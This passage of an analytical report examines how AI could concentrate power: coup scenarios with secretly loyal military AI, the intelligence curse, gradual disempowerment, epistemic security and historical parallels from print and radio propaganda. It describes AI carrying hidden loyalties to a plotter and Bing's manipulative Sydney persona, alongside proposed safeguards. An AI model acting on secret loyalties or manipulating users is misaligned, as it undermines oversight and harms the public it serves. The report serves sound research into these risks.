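How many people could such a workforce replace? Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 processors by 2030. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies use some 40% of that capacity, which gives a total of roughly 10²³. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company can run between

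10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each copy works as many hours as nearly five people. The company would therefore control the labour of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

The calculation is correct, but the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000 and support different conclusions. The report argues that AI could direct more labour towards military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today, "by orders of magnitude". It puts the world's research workforce at about 20 million. Fifty billion AI workers would be 2,500 times that number, while five million would be a quarter of it. Five million might still exceed the number of human specialists in any single field, though hardly by orders of magnitude. The report favours the upper end because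 it takes recent AI progress as a sign that the lower estimates of the brain's computing power are closer to the truth, and because engineers keep getting more work out of each chip.

The calculation assumes that AI will match people for the same amount of computation, but this has not been measured. It also uses every chip to run workers, though the company would need some chips to train new models and serve paying customers. Running copies faster also reduces how many can run at once. With a middling brain estimate of 10¹⁵, the company could run 100 million copies at human speed or one million copies a hundred times faster.

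Copies of one system are also likely to share its blind spots, so a million of them may achieve less than a million people with varied training. Research often has to wait for an experiment or a factory, however many researchers there are. Greater skill could still raise the copies' output. One cited finding is that an exceptional worker can produce 25 times as much as a typical one.

These figures all describe mental work, but a coup may also need soldiers. The report cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost 18 dollars an hour to run and could cost less than one dollar if companies mass-produced them, but it also notes that robots are far from matching humans at every physical task. The size of the workforce also matters less for a coup than whether it can replace the particular people who would have refused to take part.

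### From loyal machines to a seizure of power

Davidson explained to Filan how a coup can succeed with surprisingly few troops, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want a bloodbath within their own army, so when someone attempts a coup, they all try to be on the winning side. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even officers who dislike the plot conclude that the others have accepted it. Some plotters assemble the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see if anyone dares to object. A tenth of the army can thus defeat a majority that would have resisted if its members had known what the others thought.

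The same reasoning protects mature democracies. American soldiers expect each other to uphold the Constitution, so anyone invited to join a coup expects to be nearly alone. A robot army, by contrast, would behave as its developers had trained it to. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the constitutional crisis. A rule that military AI must stay inactive whenever the law is unclear would therefore favour whoever moved first.

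Singular loyalty leads most directly to a coup by a head of state. If robots put his commands above the law, he could order them to arrest his opponents. Secret loyalty could give the same power to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built the systems. A group with exclusive access to the best AI might break into military systems already in service. Davidson and colleagues also consider whether such a group might develop its own weapons, without human workers who could raise the alarm.

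In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one by one, and he might not need armed robots to do it. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader needs officials, lawyers and propagandists, and he has to offer them a justification they can accept. AI could do their work without needing a justification, and it could help him outmanoeuvre the courts and the opposition. This path requires the least advanced technology. Established democracies have also proved more vulnerable to executive coups than to military ones, which makes this the most credible path in the report.

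Whoever seizes power must then govern. Davidson described a case in Ghana where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country could not function well without the dissatisfied people. With enough capable AI, the rulers could have replaced those people and, later, their own allies. This prospect gives potential accomplices a selfish reason not to join.

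### When companies pay for the state

A government might also stop serving its citizens without anyone seizing power. This worry is known as the "intelligence curse", the title of a 2025 essay by Luke Drago that Davidson and colleagues cite. It alludes to the resource curse of some oil states. A government that can pay its army and officials from oil revenue needs little of its citizens' taxes or skills, so it can neglect their schools and ignore their demands for a say in government. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, it would be in a similar position. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI changed the economy very fast, elections might be too infrequent to have much influence.

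Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares this concern. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. He compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, who owned the equivalent of about 2% of US output in the Gilded Age. The same share would now be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI and related companies worth $30 trillion, with revenues of $3 trillion a year. He adds that data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's interests to the companies' and makes each reluctant to oppose the other.

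The intelligence curse doesn't follow from selectorate theory alone. In a democracy, election rules determine the size of the winning coalition, regardless of who pays the taxes. A president who needs 80 million votes still needs them when those voters have no jobs, and they can vote to tax the AI companies. For the curse to occur, the people with the money must also be able to sway or cancel elections, or ignore their results. Oil states are an imperfect guide, because many of them were never democracies. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. Many governments also took control of their oil companies, so the analogy leaves open whether AI's owners would control the state or the state would control them.

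### From one country to the world

Controlling one country would fall far short of extreme power concentration unless that country could dominate the others. Today no country has more than a quarter of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. Its profile describes how a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow everyone else combined. It could invest its enormous earnings from the monopoly in new technology and still faster growth, until it owned nearly everything.

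To illustrate how long this might take, suppose a country begins with a quarter of world output and grows by 20% a year, the top of the range that Amodei thinks AI might make possible, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03 each year. The country passes half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about 37. If the rest of the world grows by 10% instead, reaching 99% takes about 65 years. The leader would have to keep its advantage for decades, while its rivals would have strong reasons to copy it, steal from it or refuse to trade with it.

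The leading country could gain power over others more quickly by force. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it might stop others from building powerful AI, or develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. It might also claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them, though 80,000 Hours doubts that going first would give it a lasting advantage there. A coup in the country with the best AI would be more dangerous than one elsewhere, because whoever took over might inherit that country's lead.

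### Amodei's version of the worry

Much of Amodei's essay deals with the same danger. He writes that autocracies need people to carry out orders, which limits them because people often refuse to be as inhumane as a ruler wants. He is most worried about four uses of AI: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda from systems that have learned about a person over years, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". With autonomous weapons, he mainly fears that there might be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

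He ranks the possible culprits differently from the coup report. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come next, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and finally AI companies, including by implication his own. He would therefore deny China chips and supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence services, but ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

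Amodei acknowledges that a democracy armed to resist an autocracy under this policy could use the same tools to become one. The policy would also favour American AI companies, though that does not make it wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises him for treating the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

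### Reasons to doubt it

Power may remain distributed. All these scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed when the coup report appeared, and AI research may never accelerate enough to give one developer a large lead. 80,000 Hours adds that cheap, capable AI could narrow differences in ability between people and help large groups express what they want.

Rivals may catch up. Although the cost of reaching the frontier is rising, the computation needed to match a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year in figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. Less wealthy groups often reproduced frontier abilities within one to two years. In a data set of the most expensive models, four groups appear before 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. This is good evidence against a natural slide into monopoly under present conditions. It is weaker evidence about a period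 of much faster progress, when a one-year lag could mean an enormous gap in ability.

Competition between countries might not protect the people inside them either. Amodei describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers hold each other in check while each represses its own population. He is less sure than many others that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror armed with AI, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He concedes that both may prove impossible.

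Governments have police, courts and armies that can stop a company, and a company that began to stockpile weapons would break the law and attract suspicion. Amodei notes that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. These obstacles make an open corporate coup unlikely, at least while officials know what the company can do. When the coup report appeared, companies had no obligation to tell the public how capable their internal systems were. Stronger government control is also dangerous, because the officials who supervise a company could use its systems to seize power themselves.

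Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to test automated systems carefully, but they think that fear of a rival could rush deployment. Their argument is plausible for weapons that must react faster than people can, but weaker for the complete replacement of soldiers, because generals have a strong interest in keeping their army from being replaced by robots loyal only to the president. Even partial automation could help a plotter, however, if the remaining humans could no longer stop the machines.

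### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of control. They say AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with coups or with creating secret loyalties. They also say no single person should command enough military AI to seize power. To prevent this, human officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could direct a large force only through subordinates who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens.

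To enforce the rules, independent teams would search models for secret loyalties and try to get past the company's protections. Security would have to work even against the company's senior executives, who can normally demand exceptions. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers that did not all depend on one underlying model, and autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that worked independently of the AI.

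Control over dangerous abilities would vary with the ability. Developers would share strategic advice widely, so that no leader had a monopoly on it. They would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several public bodies would supervise it. The case for this arrangement is also a case against merging all frontier development into one government project, although a merger might reduce racing and improve security.

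Somebody must still decide what the law requires in a disputed case. If AI systems follow what whoever wrote a rule privately intended, that person gains a hidden form of power. If they defer completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern, but that judgement is hard to write into a rule. 80,000 Hours also warns that publicly discussing power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to act before the others.

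The greatest difficulty is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit this but reply that no single actor can remove certain protections, such as government oversight of a company or terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Those examples work best when the threat comes from a company. A president can dismiss officials who report to him, so oversight of him helps only if the legislature and courts have their own experts and access.

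They also reply that safeguards might keep leaders from being tempted, since many would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Powerful people also have reason to protect themselves against their successors. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and the US Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation, although a simple majority could abolish it. Such restraint has held partly because other people could punish anyone who abandoned it. Legislatures and companies therefore need to establish the safeguards while a leader who wanted to remove them would still need help from people who could refuse.

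## Theory: how societies could gradually lose the ability to govern themselves

A society could also lose control of its institutions without anyone plotting to take them over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen if firms, governments and ordinary users each replace people with AI for sensible reasons. The paper argues that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, an institution could thrive while the people it was meant to serve did badly.

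People constrain institutions explicitly by voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly by being necessary. Even a dictator has to feed the people who run the railways. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. Even past regimes that seized property and committed genocide relied on people, and they tended to collapse if they could not meet basic human needs. AI might remove that limit by doing the work for which regimes have needed people.

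Every AI system could do what its operator asked while the economy or the state as a whole drifted away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or on AI having hostile aims.

### The economy

People currently supply most of the labour and most of the demand in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP paid to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and because the buyer earns money by doing something useful for others. People can therefore influence what firms produce by spending their wages.

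Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex tasks too, including choosing suppliers and deciding what to invest in. A firm that insists on human oversight could then lose business to one that does not. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes human workers scarcer and automation more attractive.

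Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain prosperous, perhaps because they own shares or receive income from the state, but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Most growth might be in computing infrastructure that serves purposes no human chose. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food or housing becomes unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

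### Culture

People create the ideas that make up a culture, choose among them and pass them on. Some ideas, such as a good recipe or the use of money, spread because they help those who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful ideas have so far been naturally limited, because communities that adopted very harmful ones tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the ideas disappeared with them.

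AI already writes stories, recommends what to read and keeps lonely people company. In time, most ideas might be exchanged between AI systems, and a creed that ruined its human followers could keep spreading without them. An early and fairly harmless example of behaviour spreading between AI models is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

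AI could do harm by producing new content too quickly, even if it only made what people liked. Societies took decades to learn how to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. If AI produces more persuasive versions of these every few months, people will have less time to develop defences.

### The state

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive partly because they depended on their citizens. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that in South Korea and Taiwan, which both began as autocracies, such investment helped bring about democracy after two generations.

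AI could replace taxpayers, as in the intelligence curse, and soldiers, whose power to refuse orders protects against coups. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could also replace people in the legal system. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until the rules became too complex for anyone to understand without AI help. Officials would no longer use their own judgement when a rule produced an absurd result, and protesters would face a government that could predict unrest and needed little from them. Crime might fall and public services improve even as citizens lost influence, which would make the change harder to oppose.

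### How losses spread

Each domain could correct the others, for example if voters made the state regulate the economy, but the same connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing workers with AI have a similar reason to seek favourable laws and promote the view that automation is good for everyone.

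Solving one of these problems can also create another. Suppose wages collapse, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. Citizens would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines many of them becoming something like full-time activists, since the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. Similarly, a state that protects its people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but any influence AI had on their opinions would then have more effect on what the state does.

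### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In the decisive type, an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, typically because a superintelligence pursues the wrong goal and nothing can stop it. In the accumulative type, several AI systems cause many smaller harms, which spread through particular parts of society and then combine. These harms weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

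She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people distrust official information and governments are busy with crises at home, nobody can organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The figures are invented, and the story shows how harms could combine but gives no estimate of how likely this is.

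Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's societies are far more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Her reply explains how a collapse might become global, but gives little reason to think the survivors could never rebuild.

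Gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It treats the loss of influence and its permanence as separate conditions, and notes that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. For example, a society might be unable to run its hospitals without AI but still be able to decide who supplies the AI and on what terms.

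### Epistemic security

In Kasirzadeh's story, a blackout becomes a catastrophe partly because people cannot agree on what is happening. Epistemic security is a society's capacity to form sound beliefs and act on them in a crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it more narrowly as the ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that provide a society with reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines it as a society's collective ability "to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information".

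Seger and colleagues used workshops to work through plausible fictional crises and see what might prevent a democracy from acting in time. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers took part, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as a real example. False claims about cures, masks and the origin of the virus made it harder to coordinate a public response.

Accurate information is only part of epistemic security. Scientists may correctly identify a danger, but this helps little if the public does not believe them or if agreement comes too late to act. Epistemic security also matters for slower changes, since people have to recognise that they are losing influence before they can decide to respond.

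### When many voters ask one adviser

Reliance on AI can weaken collective judgement even if the AI is honest and nobody spreads falsehoods. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, applies to voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter judges independently and is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more reliable than any single voter and becomes almost infallible as the group grows.

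As an illustration, take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose that 20 voters copy one AI adviser, which is also right 60% of the time. When the adviser is right, the majority is almost always right too. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 voters must be right to outvote the copiers, which happens about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 73% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33). If 40 voters copy the adviser, at least 51 of the remaining 61 must be right to outvote them, which almost never happens, so the majority's chance of being right falls to about 60%. That is no better than a single voter's chance, even though each voter is as well informed as before.

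A much better adviser changes the result:

| How often the adviser is right | Majority right if 20 copy it | Majority right if 40 copy it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |

An adviser that is right 90% of the time is far more accurate than any of the voters, but when they share it, the majority is right less often than the 98% it achieved without AI. For the group to match that 98%, the adviser has to be right about 97% of the time if 20 people copy it and 98% if 40 do. The harm comes from sharing the same errors. If the 40 voters instead used 40 separate advisers, each right 90% of the time and wrong on different occasions, the majority would almost never be wrong.

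Real voters already share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so the example overstates how much independence they have to lose. It also assumes that people copy the adviser blindly, and experiments are needed to show how much they do. It still gives a reason to rely on several AI systems that fail in different ways rather than on a single system that is slightly better than the others.

### Could people notice and vote to stop it?

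Voters who saw their influence shrinking could elect a government that limited the use of AI, but Kulveit and colleagues regard most such limits as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They argue that limits cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade them and puts cautious countries at a disadvantage. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in control, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say.

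People might also see no reason to object until late in the process. In a simplified model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated every task. Loss of influence over culture may be even harder to recognise. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem: people judge their culture by preferences that the culture itself has formed, so if AI changes those preferences, they just find that they want different things. The difficulty is real, but the argument is hard to test because even contentment can be interpreted as a symptom of lost influence. Testing it requires some independent sign of that loss, such as people trying to change course and failing.

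Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and political organisation. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise before it does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a social rupture caused by the expectation of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives.

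His criticism is too sweeping. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to strengthen democratic control. They also give reasons why opposition might fail. For example, security forces could use AI to stop unrest before it grows. Still, both accounts contain little about how organised opposition might change the course of events. Such opposition would not guarantee a good outcome, because a frightened government might respond with surveillance and automated policing that make later protest harder. Timing matters a lot because voters can restrict AI most easily while the state still needs their work and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible.

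### Would the owners still be in charge?

AI systems and the companies that run them have owners, who would presumably object to losing control of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts that human culture has so far had to keep people productive and that AI would remove this constraint. But it argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either AI with the wrong goals or the concentration of power among a few people.

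Ownership has not always preserved power during rapid growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Keeping control of AI can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its AI to maximise profit, while another requires its directors to understand and approve every large decision. If approval takes days, the first company wins the customers, and the second company's directors may end up approving whatever their AI proposes.

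Formal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But people noticed British monarchs losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was beheaded. Both the monarchs and the aristocrats lost power to other people, so neither example shows power passing from humans to something else. Directors could also ask their own AI systems whether a proposed change would make them lose control, and reject it if so.

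The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it is a much weaker reason to think that people who live on wages and own few shares would keep theirs. If a small group of owners kept control while everyone else became unnecessary, ordinary business decisions would have led to extreme power concentration without a coup.

### Could AI represent citizens better?

Most people have no time to read draft laws or follow planning disputes, but an AI delegate could do both for them. It might argue for its client's interests as tirelessly as a lobbyist does for an industry. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals because they could keep up with automated institutions that people could not keep up with themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that handing decisions to AI could be good, provided the AI is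 well aligned.

Good delegates might still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. Several countries in an arms race may all want to stop, but each may fear that the others will continue in secret. Clever AI diplomats might find an agreement that everyone can verify, or they might find better ways to cheat. The jury theorem raises another concern because delegates built on the same model would tend to misjudge the same issues at the same time.

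Teams of humans and AI can also drift from what people value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams whose work reflects different values from those people would express working alone. If such teams are more efficient, they will outcompete people who work without AI, and more economic and cultural work will reflect the distorted values. Delegates would help most if citizens could compare them, overrule them and switch to a competitor, which again requires more than one supplier.

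### What a quantified model would have to show

Kulveit and colleagues explain why losses of influence might reinforce one another, but they do not estimate how strongly. The strength matters because it determines how much influence is lost in total. Suppose each loss of economic influence affects politics and culture in ways that cause a further economic loss half as large. An initial loss of 1 then grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each further loss is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 10. If each is at least as large as the one before, the losses continue until no influence remains. Protest and regulation would make each further loss smaller. But influence could still decline even if this feedback were weak, because the incentives to automate also act on each domain separately.

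Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop models of such feedback and test them against historical data. She argues that the complexity of accumulative risk, which critics might say makes it impossible to predict, is a reason to monitor the connections more closely. This is sensible advice, but it does not supply the missing estimates. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces the causes of six risks step by step, including gradual loss of control. His method shows where someone might intervene, but he deliberately does not quantify the risk.

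*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society whose institutions concentrate on visible crises, neglect long-term problems and lose the experts who could have dealt with them, until rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. The society passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with measures such as a formal right to contest AI decisions. These dates can be no more reliable than the rates of decay in the equations, and there are no data from which to estimate those rates because no country has yet handed over its government to AI. The simulation usefully shows that the process is coherent, but not that real institutions behave this way.

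The first step would have to be measuring how much influence has shifted from people to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. No single measure would be enough to show that people had lost control. AI might write most of a country's laws because legislators had lost control, or because they used it to draft quickly but still read its drafts and often rejected them. Kulveit and colleagues list telling such cases apart among the open research questions.

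## Historical evidence from print, radio, social media and one-party states

People who warn about AI's effect on information often cite earlier cases: printed manuals for witch-hunters, propaganda on the radio, hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar, and the famines that followed when communist governments took control of farming. All of these cases involved false beliefs and many deaths. It is harder to establish how many people died because of how information flowed, and how many would have died anyway because someone in power wanted to kill them or take their grain.

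### Print and the witch hunts

In *Nexus*, Harari uses early printing to illustrate how truth tends to lose an open contest with fiction. Although printing often gets credit for the scientific revolution, he points out that Copernicus's book on the movements of the planets failed to sell out its first few hundred copies, while a guide to finding and killing witches was one of the successes of the early book trade. The Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published this guide, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), in 1487, after church authorities had obstructed his campaigns. He described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told secular judges how to convict them, using torture and hearsay that courts did not normally allow. Writing for Religion News Service, a teacher of the philosophy of witchcraft and the ethics of digital technology calls the parallels with false information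 online "striking – and instructive".

The timing is consistent with printing having contributed to the witch trials. Belief in witches is much older than printing, but for centuries the Church refused to act on it, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to stop people from prosecuting witches. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Most books of the time had a single edition, but the *Malleus* had fourteen by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620.

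City records allow a more exact test. About a quarter of 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held at least one witch trial. Between 1400 and 1650, a city's odds of holding its first trial in a given year were about 30% higher if printers had issued 2.8 editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years than if they had issued the average of 1.1. A first trial was also more likely after other trials nearby. Trade links to important cities mattered most. A city one standard deviation above average in its ties to other well-connected cities had nearly 13 times the odds of starting trials.

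However, a city's distance from the presses that printed the book made no difference. The only statistical evidence for print is therefore that first trials became more common across the whole region in the years after more editions appeared. Anything else that changed across the region in those years could have produced the same pattern. Printers may also have issued new editions because interest in witches was already growing. But only five of the nine cities where they printed the book held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. There is also direct evidence of the book's influence, since Nuremberg's council was consulting it by 1489 and officials in Trier used it in the 1580s to justify their trials.

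Religious rivalry is the main competing explanation for the witch trials. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, argue that Catholic and Protestant authorities prosecuted witches to advertise their power to protect people from Satan, much as political parties campaign hardest where voters are undecided. They collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries and used 424 battles in Europe's religious wars to measure how fiercely the churches were competing. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people tried. The figure falls to about 3% after accounting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them.

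| Country | Religious battles | People tried | Tried per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 | 1,373 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 | 326 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 | 246 |
| Scotland | 32 | 3,563 | 5,090 |
| Italy | 15 | 604 | 50 |
| Spain | 8 | 1,949 | 229 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 | 9,796 |

Leeson and Russ's figures for Italy and Spain suggest that print alone was not enough to cause widespread witch trials. Both countries had printing presses, but the Catholic Church faced little competition there, and few people went on trial. Their figures for Switzerland and the Netherlands don't fit their own theory well, at least if battles are a good measure of competition. The Dutch fought 54 battles and tried few witches, while the Swiss fought four and had the highest rate of trials in the data. Print and church competition are also compatible explanations. Rival churches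 may have wanted a way to prove their strength, and the *Malleus* gave them one by explaining how to try witches.

Before a printed witch-hunting manual could lead to a trial, magistrates had to read it, believe it and act on it. This took years, and the link between new editions and first trials does not appear if one counts only editions from the previous five years. AI can produce an accusation in seconds and could also help a court assess it, so sceptics might lose the time they once had to object, although AI can also help the sceptics.

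The witch hunts complicate Harari's faith in decentralised institutions, because local self-government and courts did not protect people by themselves. Courts carried out the persecution, and free and imperial cities, which governed themselves, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, but cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading association, had 82% lower odds. Much depended on whether judges kept to ordinary rules of evidence, which Kramer urged them to relax.

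### German radio under two governments

The evidence from German radio is better, because the same transmitters served opposing political sides within a few years. Before 1929, German radio carried concerts and lectures but almost no politics. From 1929, the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, used it to defend themselves and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio. Nazi officials had appeared on it four times in the previous ten years, but they appeared 28 times in the next five weeks, and Hitler spoke 16 times.

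Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these reversals to separate the effect of radio from that of its content. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain, then compared how votes changed in districts with good and bad reception. They estimate that radio reduced the Nazi vote in September 1930 from 22.3% to 18.2%, but increased it in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, from 41.0% to 43.9%.

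Radio influenced both elections, but the direction of its effect depended on who controlled it. The comparison also suggests that centralisation is dangerous. In the second half of 1932, the government put the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to carry a daily "Government Hour". When Hitler took office a few months later, he took control of an already centralised broadcasting system.

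Radio did not bring the Nazis to power, however. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among politicians around President Hindenburg, after an election in which his party had lost votes and while radio broadcasts were still hostile to him. The Depression had ruined many voters' trust in the governing parties. In the campaign of March 1933, the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. The 2.9 percentage points that Adena and colleagues attribute to radio are about a quarter of the party's gain since November, so most of the gain had other causes. Some historians think propaganda added little to the effect of those causes.

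After the Nazis established their dictatorship, the effect of radio depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues measured historical anti-Semitism partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, better radio reception was associated with more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and more deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. Better reception was associated with fewer of both in towns that had a Jewish community but no such history, so the propaganda seems to have backfired there.

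One of the most important differences between radio and AI is that a broadcaster has to send everyone the same speech, including people it will repel, while a chatbot could find out what each person already believes and choose an argument to suit them. But listeners to a broadcast know what everyone else has heard, which helps them act together. Private conversations lack this advantage unless people know that others are having similar ones.

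### Rwanda's RTLM

The radio station RTLM, which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993, is the most cited example of a medium inciting mass murder. Between half a million and a million people died in the genocide of April to July 1994. During those months, RTLM called the Tutsi minority cockroaches, urged Hutus to kill them, and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

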